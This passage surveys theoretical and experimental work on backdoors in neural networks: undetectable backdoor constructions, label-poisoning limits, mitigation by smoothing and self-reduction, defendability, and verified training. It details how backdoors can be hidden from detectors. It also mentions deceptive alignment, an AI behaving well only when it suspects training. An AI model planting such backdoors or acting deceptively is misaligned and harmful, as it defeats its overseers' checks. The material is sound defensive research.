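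No known efficient algorithm finds the best vector. The best one available only gets the features down to about 10 in this example. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can get the features below 1/m^c, for any fixed c > 0. A dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing z first and the matrix afterwards.

Their theorem compares the backdoored network with one from the same training procedure and an honest random matrix. Up to logarithmic factors,

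total variation distance ≤ √(m/n)

backdoor strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

The total variation distance is the largest advantage any test can have in telling the two kinds of network apart, even with unlimited computing time. The strength compares the collisions that the key produces with the closest collision an efficient attacker can find without it. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about 2^100/(1,000β), or 10^27/β. With 1,000 features, the distance rises to about 0.3 and the guaranteed strength falls below 1, so the theorem is no longer useful. Stronger compression makes the backdoor more powerful and harder to detect, but it leaves the later layers with less information about the input.

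The two kinds of matrix differ slightly because the dishonest trainer starts from z. A matrix with many suitable vectors is then more likely to come up than one with few. If N is the number of suitable vectors for a random matrix, the Rényi divergence between the two distributions is

ln( E[N²] / E[N]² )

which is small if N varies little from one matrix to the next. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the ratio exceeds 1 by only about m/n when m is large but much smaller than n. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence.

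This guarantee covers slow tests as well as fast ones, but an advantage of 0.1 is much larger than cryptographers normally accept. A simple test that sums the squares of the matrix's entries comes close to the limit. In the example, the sum is about 1,000,000 for an honest matrix, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and about 100 less for a backdoored one. For a single network, the test's advantage is only about 3 percentage points. But across 1,000 backdoored networks from the same trainer, each with its own key, the average sum would be more than two standard errors below the honest value.

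The condition on the later layers excludes ordinary ReLU units. It allows leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small number, but if that number is 0.01, each layer of them can increase β by a factor of 100. In the example, the guaranteed strength is still about 10^7 for a network with 10 layers, but it falls below 1 at 14 layers.

No later layer may compress its input either, which rules out a standard classifier with ten outputs. The theorem suits networks that produce embeddings, long lists of numbers that other programs compare. In a classifier, someone with the key could still find collisions, but the proof that nobody else can find equally good ones would fail.

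Bogdanov and colleagues built a small embedding network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothes. A linear classifier using these embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. However, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 features, and at that ratio the theorem's lower bound on the strength is far below 1.

The researchers separately tested how hard it is to find collisions, using single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 features. The key's collisions were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best that three search algorithms found. These keys were stronger than the theorem allows, so statistical closeness no longer holds. A standard test still found nothing unusual in the rows of a backdoored matrix. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test would, but they have not proved it.

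It is less clear how much harm such a backdoor could do. The researchers mention false negatives and false positives in sensitive systems. But z looks like random noise, so adding it to a picture of a boot, even greatly amplified, gives a noisy picture of a boot. A network that treats the two pictures alike has not made a mistake. The danger is greater in systems that rely on different inputs having different embeddings, for example to check whether somebody has altered a file.

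An honest trainer could also use the key as proof of ownership. Anyone can check it by comparing the model's outputs for z and for an all-zeros input, and nobody else can produce such a key efficiently.

### Backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers

The weights of most pre-trained networks come from long training and follow no known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues had to choose a clean model for comparison. They modified only the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier, which turn its internal features into a score for each class. They added a signal along a secret sparse direction, and Gaussian noise to mask it. Their clean model is the original classifier with only the noise added.

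A tester who knows the original weights can subtract them. The remainder is either pure noise or noise with extra variance along the secret direction, and telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem. If that problem is hard, the tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. For classifiers with several fully connected layers, the proof adds the signal to one layer at a time and shows that each step barely changes the tester's chances.

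Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB, a collection of photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, noised reference | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
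| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The Vision Transformers lost little accuracy, but the ResNet-18 models lost 7 to 9 points. A client who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice the drop. If a backdoored model and its reference were indistinguishable, no efficient measurement, including accuracy, could separate them.

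The theorem describes the limit of very wide layers and does not apply to the networks in the table. It requires the ratio of the signal's variance to the noise's variance to be far below k·√(ln d/t), where d is the layer's width, k is the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction, and t is the number of modified weight vectors. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this threshold is about 17, but the actual ratio was over 9,000. With a ratio that high, a tester who had the original weights could find the backdoor just by measuring how far the weights had moved. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the ratio, relative to k, did not increase systematically with width in their experiments, which they consider compatible with the theorem.

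Clients rarely have the original weights, and existing detectors did badly without them. For each of the nine settings, the researchers ran three detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noised references. They measured a detector's advantage as the absolute difference between the shares of the two groups that it flagged. The mean advantage was 0.12, which is hard to interpret because chance alone produces differences of that size between groups of ten.

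In total, Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small trigger, flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 reference models. FeatureRE, which examines a network's internal features, flagged 29 backdoored models and 28 reference models. UNICORN, which combines both approaches, flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 reference models, so it may have a weak ability to detect the backdoor. In two settings its advantage was 0.50.

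Further training on a few hundred clean images reduced attack success on SVHN from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18, but only from 75.5% to 71.1% for the ConvNet.

### The dispute over the clean reference

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, objected that ordinary training would not produce a noised classifier. They also criticised the proof's reliance on ReLU units, since many modern networks use other kinds. This second objection matters less because the ReLU assumption helps to show that the signal passes from layer to layer, whereas the reduction from sparse PCA concerns only the weights.

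Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated the first objection. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it behaves. If the original classifier is clean and the noised one produces the same outputs, a sound detector must classify both as clean. But the detector cannot distinguish the noised model from the backdoored one, so it cannot flag the backdoored model without also flagging the noised one. An impossibility proof needs only one set of clean models that defeats every detector, so it doesn't matter that nobody would normally produce the noised model.

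This argument is valid against detectors that must never flag a harmless model, but a client could accept a less strict detector. If honest suppliers do not add Gaussian noise to their final layers, a test that detects the noise would catch the backdoored models and raise no false alarms in practice. The theorem does not rule out such a test, because the test would also flag the noised references. No one knows whether the test is possible, however, since the noise might blend in with the irregularities of trained weights. Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this gap by comparing backdoored models with the output of the training algorithm the client had asked for.

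The noised models agreed with the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images, depending on the setting, and the theorem guarantees agreement only where the original classifier is sufficiently confident. The triggers worked about as rarely on the noised models as on the originals, so the noise did not introduce a backdoor by accident.

Eggen and colleagues wanted a backdoored network that is hard to distinguish from an ordinarily trained one, without added noise. They observed that any network that separates two classes must contain an internal direction from one to the other. Their backdoor strengthens a sparse version of such a direction, so that a trigger can more easily push images of one class into the other.

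Eggen and colleagues have no proof that this backdoor is undetectable. The sparse PCA argument does not apply, because trained weights are not Gaussian and the direction is not random. A defender can even estimate the direction, and with ten classes there are only 45 pairs to examine. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test would succeed for suitable settings, because trained weights vary so much along many directions that one more strong direction would not stand out. They could not say which settings are suitable. They also assume that the defender cannot train clean networks for comparison, which is less plausible for a common architecture and a public dataset.

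In tests on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images, attack success ranged from 85% to 100% across 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. Neural Cleanse did not identify the backdoor in any of them. However, the triggers often worked on clean networks too. In one case, the trigger made a clean Vision Transformer classify 91% of car images as trucks, compared with 95% for the backdoored one, so the backdoor added little. In another case, with two types of blood cell, the trigger's success rate was 0% on the clean network and 89% on the backdoored one. Accuracy on unmodified images usually fell only slightly, but it fell by 9 percentage points for one ResNet-18.

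Neither group has yet proved that a backdoored version of a practical pre-trained network is indistinguishable from an ordinarily trained one. Choudhary and colleagues have a proof for a reference model of their own design, while Eggen and colleagues use the more natural reference model but rely on a conjecture.

### Backdoors that enter through the labels

In all these constructions, the attacker directly controls the weights or the random numbers. An attacker who can only tamper with training data has much less freedom. By Kaneko's theorem, which has a short proof, a defender can reconstruct a trigger rule planted only through poisoned labels.

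This rule is a function V, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker labels examples according to V and runs an efficient training procedure on them, producing a model that misbehaves when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally otherwise. Anyone can use this model as a classifier for V by giving it an input and checking whether it misbehaves. The training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for V. If the model misses 5% of triggers and misbehaves on 3% of other inputs, the classifier has the same error rates.

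If V can be learned efficiently, the defender can run the attacker's procedure on a fresh set of labelled examples and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. If V is too hard to learn, for instance because it depends on a pseudorandom function, the attacker's training fails as well. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the defender can read a key that is part of the input or the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

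The theorem also covers poisoned preference data (used to train language models on human judgements) if the attacker derives the data from such labels. It does not cover attackers who adapt the training inputs themselves to the secret, or who change the weights or the random numbers, as in all the constructions above.

Kaneko tested four language models on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, with an easy or a hard secret rule determining which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum, divided by 1,024, left a remainder of at least 512. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples, but the defender trained its copy to identify whether an input was a trigger.

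With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy on the easy rule was 86% to 94%, and the defender's was 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The hard rule is a small instance of learning with rounding, a problem related to learning with errors. With only 16 numbers, it is far too small for cryptography, and a specialised algorithm might well solve it. It is hard for gradient descent because, as with parity, averages over the data contain almost no information about the secret weights. The experiment therefore supports the claim about what ordinary fine-tuning can install but does not test cryptographic hardness.

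Kaneko adapted three published attacks and found the same pattern. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but this did not make their rules harder to learn from labelled examples.

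The theorem assumes that the defender has such examples, but a client who has never seen the backdoor triggered has none. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor. A backdoor planted through labels may therefore go unnoticed even though its rule is easy to learn.

Kaneko measured how much this matters for triggers that require up to ten particular strings to appear together. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to reach 5% error. In a second version, the defender did not know the rule and searched the backdoored model for likely triggers using PICCOLO, an existing trigger-finding method. The defender then labelled inputs by checking whether the model misbehaved. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times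 as many, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also required the defender to know which malicious response to look for.

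## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. The researcher Or Zamir, who helped prove that backdoors can be undetectable, compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The client would put all the answers from every externally trained model through the same cleaning procedure. Cryptographers have found procedures that provably work, but so far only for small hidden changes or for data with a strong mathematical structure.

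### Averaging over random noise

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested cleaning a model with randomised smoothing, which replaces the model's answer on an input x with its most common answer on noisy copies of x. The client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Suppose that a share p of all such copies gets the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every input within an ℓ2 distance of

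R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the two classes meet at a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies of x fall on one side of the boundary, x is 2.33 standard deviations from it and has to move that far before the other label becomes equally common.

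A backdoor has no effect on the smoothed answer if its hidden change is shorter than R. For example, a signature in the lowest bits of 513 colour values moves an image by less than 0.09, on a scale where each colour runs from 0 to 1. But smoothing is slow, because to be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.99, the client has to run the model on about 700 noisy copies and get the same label every time. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, also describes a trade-off in the choice of σ. More noise raises R directly, but also pushes p towards one half and makes the answers less accurate.

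If the hidden change is longer than R, smoothing guarantees nothing. It fails against the backdoor in networks with random Fourier features, whatever σ the client chooses, because adding the key also reverses the answers on the noisy copies. If 80% of the noisy copies of x get the answer +1, then about 80% of the noisy copies of x plus the key get −1, so the smoothed answer flips too. More generally, a trainer who knows how much noise the client will add can prepare a larger change. Removing the backdoor might then take so much noise that the classifier would be useless on ordinary inputs.

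The trainer can also make the model mislabel one particular photograph and nearly all noisy copies of it. The smoothed classifier then mislabels the photograph too, and the formula certifies that this wrong answer is stable. Noisy copies of one photograph almost never appear in test data, so the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

### Making the trainer's choices irrelevant

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), presented at the theory conference STOC in 2025, uses the structure of the data instead of the neighbourhood of one input. Many different models can have the same high accuracy on a task, and the paper defines a backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice among these models.

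Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The trainer could sell taxpayers small changes that get a return approved, as Snoogle did with loans. The trainer could also build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass without any changes.

A mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model M and draw trusted labelled examples from the data distribution D. It is secure if there is a "canonical" distribution of clean models, which may depend on D but not on M, and two conditions hold for every M with a sufficiently low error:

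- The mitigator's output is essentially the same as a model drawn from the canonical distribution.
- The output also has a low error.

Alam and Saalmann express the same idea with a simulator, as cryptographers often do. They require that some algorithm, the simulator, can produce nearly the same answers as the mitigator without ever seeing M. Anything the trainer hid in M can then have little effect on the mitigator's output.

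A client with enough data and computing power could satisfy both conditions by discarding M and training a new model. A useful mitigator must therefore use far fewer resources than retraining. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a local one cleans the output for a single input, which can take far less work.

The client does not have to trust the trainer. It can check that M's error is at most ε₀ using on the order of 1/ε₀² trusted examples. But it must assume something about the data's distribution, because Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also proved that no mitigator can be secure for every distribution.

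### Asking random questions instead of the real one

The main tool is random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gets a random 15% of all calculations wrong. To find 37 + 45, the client picks a random number such as 80 and asks for 37 + 80, which is 17, and 45 − 80, which is 65. The client then asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the client repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even if the client doesn't know which calculations the calculator gets wrong.

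The same idea works for polynomials. Let f(x, y) = x² + y in arithmetic modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts. The client wants f(1, 2) but has only a model of f that may be wrong at that point.

1. The client picks a random direction, such as (2, 3), and considers the points (1 + 2t, 2 + 3t). At t = 0 this is the original point.
2. The client queries the model at t = 1, 2 and 3, which gives the points (3, 5), (5, 1) and (0, 4). The correct values there are 0, 5 and 4.
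3. Along this line f is a polynomial of degree 2 in t, so three values determine it. Its value at t = 0 is three times the value at t = 1, minus three times the value at t = 2, plus the value at t = 3. This is 3·0 − 3·5 + 4 = −11, which equals 3 modulo 7.

The result is correct, since f(1, 2) = 1 + 2 = 3, and it doesn't depend on the model's answer at (1, 2).

Because the direction is random, each of the three points is equally likely to be any of the 49 pairs. If the model is wrong on five of them, the chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 15/49, or 31%. Over 100 random directions, the probability that half or more of the results are wrong is below 0.1%. For a polynomial of degree d, each direction takes d + 1 queries, and Alam and Saalmann require the model's error to be at most 1/(3(d + 1)).

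Local mitigation can require far less data than training a new model. A polynomial of degree 2 in 1,000 variables has about 500,000 coefficients, and learning them from scratch takes at least as many examples. The local mitigator needs three queries per direction, regardless of the number of variables.

### Which data the theorems cover

Real numbers are harder to work with, because evenly spaced points on a line may fall outside the range of valid inputs or where ordinary data are rare. A model can be wrong at such points and still be accurate on average. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore choose random points on one line through the client's input so that each point, taken alone, is distributed like ordinary data.

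Picking points evenly along a random line doesn't achieve this. Suppose that the inputs are spread uniformly through a ball in 100 dimensions and the client's input is the centre. Half of the points picked evenly along a radius would be in its inner half, but only 2^(−100) of the ball's volume is that close to the centre. Nearly all of the volume is near the surface, so the client has to query points there and extrapolate back to the centre, which magnifies errors. If two points lie at 98% and 99% of the radius, and the model's answers are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the straight line through them is off by about 0.2 at the centre.

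They proved that secure mitigation is possible for three kinds of data:

- **Nearly linear labels.** The inputs are uniform on a bounded convex set in n dimensions, and the correct labels are close to a linear function. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples. Errors can grow by a factor of order n.
- **Nearly polynomial labels.** The inputs are as before and the labels are close to a polynomial of degree d. Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2.
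- **Nearly Fourier-heavy labels.** The inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities, and it is Fourier-heavy if none of the non-zero weights is very small.

In the two real-valued cases, the trainer can still shift an answer anywhere within the error margin. If the errors in the correct labels are random noise, an improved mitigator for linear functions removes this bias on average. It also slows the growth of errors from order n to about n^0.9, which is a drop from 100 to 63 when n = 100.

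The Fourier-heavy case gives a global mitigator. An accurate model must put a noticeable weight on every parity that matters, so the client can find these parities by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool from cryptography. The client then estimates the weights from trusted examples and discards the model. This method covers decision trees that reach an answer within log₂ n yes-or-no questions, or about ten for n = 1,000. A standard algorithm for learning such trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or 10^30 here, while the mitigator runs in polynomial time. However, the mitigator requires the suspect model's error to be at most of order 1/n², or about one in a million.

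Models used in practice rarely meet these requirements. The real-valued theorems apply to models that predict a number, so they do not cover the bank's decision to approve or refuse a loan. Real inputs are rarely uniform on a convex set, and few models are accurate enough to tolerate a 160,000-fold increase in error.

Nobody knows whether anything similar is possible for language. The client would have to turn one prompt into several random prompts that each look like ordinary text, then compute the right reply to the original from the replies to the random ones. This works for polynomials because a simple equation connects their values along a line, but researchers know of no such equation for text. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way, and also ask whether smoothing and oblivious defence can be combined.

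### Better answers without a verdict on the input

Cleaning an answer may also be possible where detecting a malicious input is not. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved this for an honestly trained model facing malicious inputs, a different problem from backdoors. The trainer publishes a model f, which an attacker studies before sending a set of inputs. A defence by detection has to flag the inputs if f gets too many of them wrong, while a defence by mitigation may use extra data or computing time to give better answers than f would.

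For classification, mitigation and detection are equivalent. A defender who can mitigate can also detect, by comparing the improved labels with those of f and flagging the inputs if too many differ. This comparison fails for a task such as writing text, because two good answers to the same question may have nothing in common.

Gluch and colleagues built a generative task that separates the two defences. Each training example contains a digital signature of the same fixed message. A question of level k contains a proof that k different signatures of this message exist, and a correct answer proves that k + √k (rounded down) exist. The proofs are zk-SNARKs, short proofs that anyone can check quickly and that reveal only that the claim is true, so the signatures stay hidden. Half of the questions are encrypted, and a model can answer them without decrypting them.

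Suppose the trainer collects 10,000 signatures, so f can prove levels up to 10,000. An attacker starts with a question of level 1, feeds f's answer back in as the next question, and continues until f fails, close to level 10,000. The attacker then encrypts this last question. A detector can't distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted question or tell that f's encrypted answer is wrong. But a mitigator can collect about 200 more signatures and answer correctly. The attacker can't reach harder questions without collecting thousands of signatures, because f contains proofs but almost no signatures.

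In general, if the trainer uses K examples, a mitigator needs on the order of √K extra examples and withstands attackers who have up to a fixed fraction of K. No detector works, even if it has polynomially many extra examples and the attacker has only a constant number. The theorem assumes secure zk-SNARKs, unforgeable signatures, and identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which derives each user's key from a name.

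Under further cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues proved a similar result about computing time. They showed that a defence that computes more after it sees the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. This agrees with experiments from 2025 in which language models became more robust when they used more computation for each answer. In the abstract of the talk *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, Gluch calls the separation a rule of thumb for allocating computing resources when safety is the goal. The theorem is weak evidence for such a rule, because it uses one artificial task to show only that tasks with this separation exist.

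### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A client could also wait until someone uses a backdoor and try to recognise the trigger then. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined when this is possible through a game about a class of classifiers:

1. The attacker picks a data distribution and a clean classifier f from the class.
2. A random draw from the distribution becomes the trigger x\*.
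3. The attacker picks a backdoored classifier f\* from the class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which. The defender sees the classifier's complete description and can draw more inputs, but only with labels from that same classifier.

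The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must not know it when choosing f. Otherwise the attacker could start with a classifier that has an exception at x\* and produce f\* by removing that exception and adding one elsewhere. The defender then couldn't tell f from f\*.

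If computing time is unlimited, defending is about as easy as learning. The defender's best possible confidence is 1 − Θ(vε), where v is the VC dimension, or one half if that is larger. The defender trains a new classifier on about 1/(5ε) examples labelled by the suspect classifier, then checks whether the two agree on the given input. Such a small sample usually contains no input on which f and f\* differ, so the new classifier resembles f even if the suspect one is f\*. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. With v = 10 and ε = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 examples, and the defender loses at most about 0.015% of the time.

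When v is large compared with 1/ε, no defender can do much better than guessing, because the attacker can choose v points that the class can label in every possible way and change the label of just one.

With limited computing time, any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but Christiano and colleagues constructed artificial classes that are easy to defend and infeasible to learn. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, they found a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. The defender counts the checks made along the input's path through the tree before it reaches an output, and raises an alarm if there are too many.

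For example, suppose that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^(−60). The two trees give different answers on every input that follows the same two paths as the trigger. For these inputs to be rare enough, the two paths together must have at least 60 questions. In the clean tree, fewer than one in a million random inputs follow a path of 30 or more questions. The trigger's path in the backdoored tree is therefore almost always longer than 30 questions, so it can be identified by the length of its path.

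If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker chooses a pseudorandom function f and makes f\* by changing its answer only at x\*. The program for f\* contains a stored wrong answer for x\* and a "punctured" key, which works everywhere except at x\* and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. Obfuscation hides that the program treats x\* differently, and without the full key the defender can't tell that the stored answer is wrong.

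The positive results do not protect the bank from Snoogle's signature backdoor. Its triggers contain valid signatures, so they are not random draws from ordinary loan applications.

Christiano and colleagues were concerned with a different danger, deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system might learn to behave well whenever it finds signs that it is in training, and badly otherwise. They note that the analogy with backdoors is imperfect, because nobody would have inserted this behaviour for a random trigger. Retraining may not fix the problem, since a similar training process produced it. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model arrives at its answer, as the one for decision trees does.

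### Proving that the training was honest

A client who pays only for computing power could try to prevent the backdoor instead. The client specifies the training algorithm and the data, and the trainer returns the model with a zk-SNARK, a proof that this algorithm produces these weights from these data. The proof rules out an added signature check or any later change to the weights, and the client can verify it without repeating the training.

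However, the proof also has to cover the random numbers, since the backdoor in networks with random Fourier features enters through them. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together in a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple version of this protocol, each server commits to a secret random string, then all the servers reveal their strings and add them bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one server is honest and no server can withdraw after seeing the others' strings.

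If the client has private training data, the client and the trainer can use secure two-party computation instead. The trainer then cannot depart from the agreed algorithm and learns nothing about the data.

The main drawback is that the trainer has to do considerably more work than honest training alone requires. Alam and Saalmann say that these methods need more practical work to be efficient enough for large models. Verification is also much harder when the client is paying for expertise, because if the trainer chooses the architecture, the data and the algorithm, the client has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

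A proof of honest training also does not stop data poisoning. It shows that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly on certain data, but not that nobody tampered with the data. If someone has added mislabelled examples containing a trigger, correct training will produce a backdoored model with a valid proof.

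## What the theorems assume and how far they reach

Some theorems about robustness need no unproven assumptions about computation, while others assume that certain lattice problems have no fast algorithm. Their scope also varies, from one artificial task to every model of some kind. In the table, the limited party is the one whose computing power or access the theorem restricts.

| Result | What it shows | Limited party | Assumption | Size of the change |
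|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap, Schmidt and colleagues | Some data need about √d times more examples for robust learning | Nobody | None | A fixed ℓ∞ budget, such as 0.1 |
| Robust PAC learning, Hanneke and Shaeiri | Every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable | Nobody | None | Any fixed set of changes |
| SQ bound, Bubeck and colleagues | Some task is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly | Learner, who sees only averages | None | Any ℓ2 budget above ρ, which can be tiny |
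| Halfspaces with wrong labels, Diakonikolas and colleagues | Some data make proper robust learning slow | Learner | Approximate 3SAT takes exponential time | ℓ∞ budget γ |
| Encoded labels, Degwekar and colleagues | Some task is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly | Learner | One-way functions | One bit |
| Signed inputs, Garg and colleagues | Some task has a classifier that only attackers with unlimited time can reliably fool | Attacker | One-way functions | As many coordinates as a code can correct |
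| Signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier can hide a backdoor | Tester, who can only query | One-way functions | n + 1 coordinates for an n-bit signature |
| CLWE backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any network with random Fourier features can hide a backdoor | Tester, who sees all weights | Lattice problems | ℓ2 length of 2√k or more |
| Sparse PCA backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues | A simple ReLU network can hide a backdoor | Tester, who sees all weights | Planted clique | Up to about √d coordinates |
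| Random first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | Certain deep networks can hide a backdoor | Attackers without the key, but not the tester | Lattice problems, only to keep others from finding the key | 1 in every coordinate |
| Obfuscated backdoor, Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network can hide a backdoor if honest trainers obfuscate theirs too | Tester, who sees all weights | Obfuscation | A small change |

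### One hard task or every model

Each hardness theorem about learning proves that there is a task on which efficient learners fail, and the theorist is free to design that task. None of the theorems implies that recognising photographs is such a task, or that robust machine learning is infeasible in general.

The signature backdoor applies much more widely, because a trainer can add it to any classifier, even a perfectly robust one. A client cannot avoid it by choosing an easier task, another architecture or a better training method. Most models presumably contain no such backdoor, but no feasible number of queries can rule one out.

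The result is no longer this general when the client can read the code, because the signature check is then visible. The theorems for that case apply only to particular families of networks or require the client to accept an obfuscated model.

The input also needs room for a signature. A 512-bit signature takes up 86 random letters and digits, which would look odd in the address field of a loan application. Undetectability covers the model but not the inputs that trigger the backdoor, so a bank clerk might notice the application even though no test of the model would reveal the backdoor.

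The theorem on robust PAC learning is also general, since it covers every class of finite VC dimension. It doesn't conflict with the hardness theorems, because it allows the learner unlimited computing time.

### What asymptotic statements leave out

An asymptotic theorem describes how a cost grows with the size of the problem, and it may not describe the cost at sizes that occur in practice. One assumption in the table, made by Diakonikolas and colleagues, was that solving 3SAT takes exponential time, even approximately. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an asymptotic theorem, proving that an algorithm can solve 3SAT exactly in time 2^(o(n)), where the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of the number of variables n as n grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with an algorithm that one of the company's unreleased models had found.

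The lower bound for halfspaces therefore no longer has a valid proof, and neither does the conclusion that ℓ∞ attacks are harder to learn against than ℓ2 attacks in that setting. But the refutation doesn't provide a faster learner, because the original proof turns a fast learner into a fast 3SAT algorithm and not the reverse. The new algorithm is also useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best proven running time tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

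On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems that runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n). When n goes from 256 to 512, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512. These figures leave out constants, and the actual algorithm's exponent also grows with k, the number of components in the lattice.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, saw the results two weeks before publication. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical. The two standards keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing k, so how the attack scales with n does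 not directly apply to them.

Asymptotic security can be just as uninformative. The CLWE backdoor becomes undetectable as the dimension grows, but a tester could easily find a key with only ten non-zero coordinates. Cryptographers therefore estimate how many steps the best known attack would take for each key size. A scheme with 128 bits of security should take about 2^128 steps to break. A signature backdoor can use the estimates for its signature scheme, but the proofs for the CLWE and sparse PCA backdoors don't provide any.

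### The assumptions in late 2026

Some results, such as the data gap and the SQ bound, rest on no unproven assumptions, so no new algorithm can overturn them. The weakest of the cryptographic assumptions is that one-way functions exist, because it requires only that at least one function be hard to invert. Even if factoring became easy, for example, ciphers and hash functions could still be one-way.

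*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) argues that AI is unlikely to break symmetric cryptography because designers remove any mathematical structure that an attacker could exploit, and researchers have attacked the main designs for decades. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on the cipher AES, but only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. Aumasson has a stake as a designer of the hash function BLAKE3, but the argument is convincing for ciphers and hash functions.

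Aumasson's broader prediction, that language models would break no established scheme, now looks doubtful. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies' tests of unreleased models had exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, but they do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers of November. Both companies plan to replace the encryption in their own systems by mid-2027.

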